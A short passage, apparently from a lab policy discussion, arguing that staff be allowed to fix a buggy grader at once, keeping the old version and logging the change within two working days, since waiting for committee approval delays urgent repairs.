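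Formal approval could also delay urgent repairs. A grader that marks correct answers wrong because of rounding shouldn't stay in use for three weeks until a committee can meet. The lab could let staff fix such a bug immediately, provided they keep the old version and complete the log entry within two working days.
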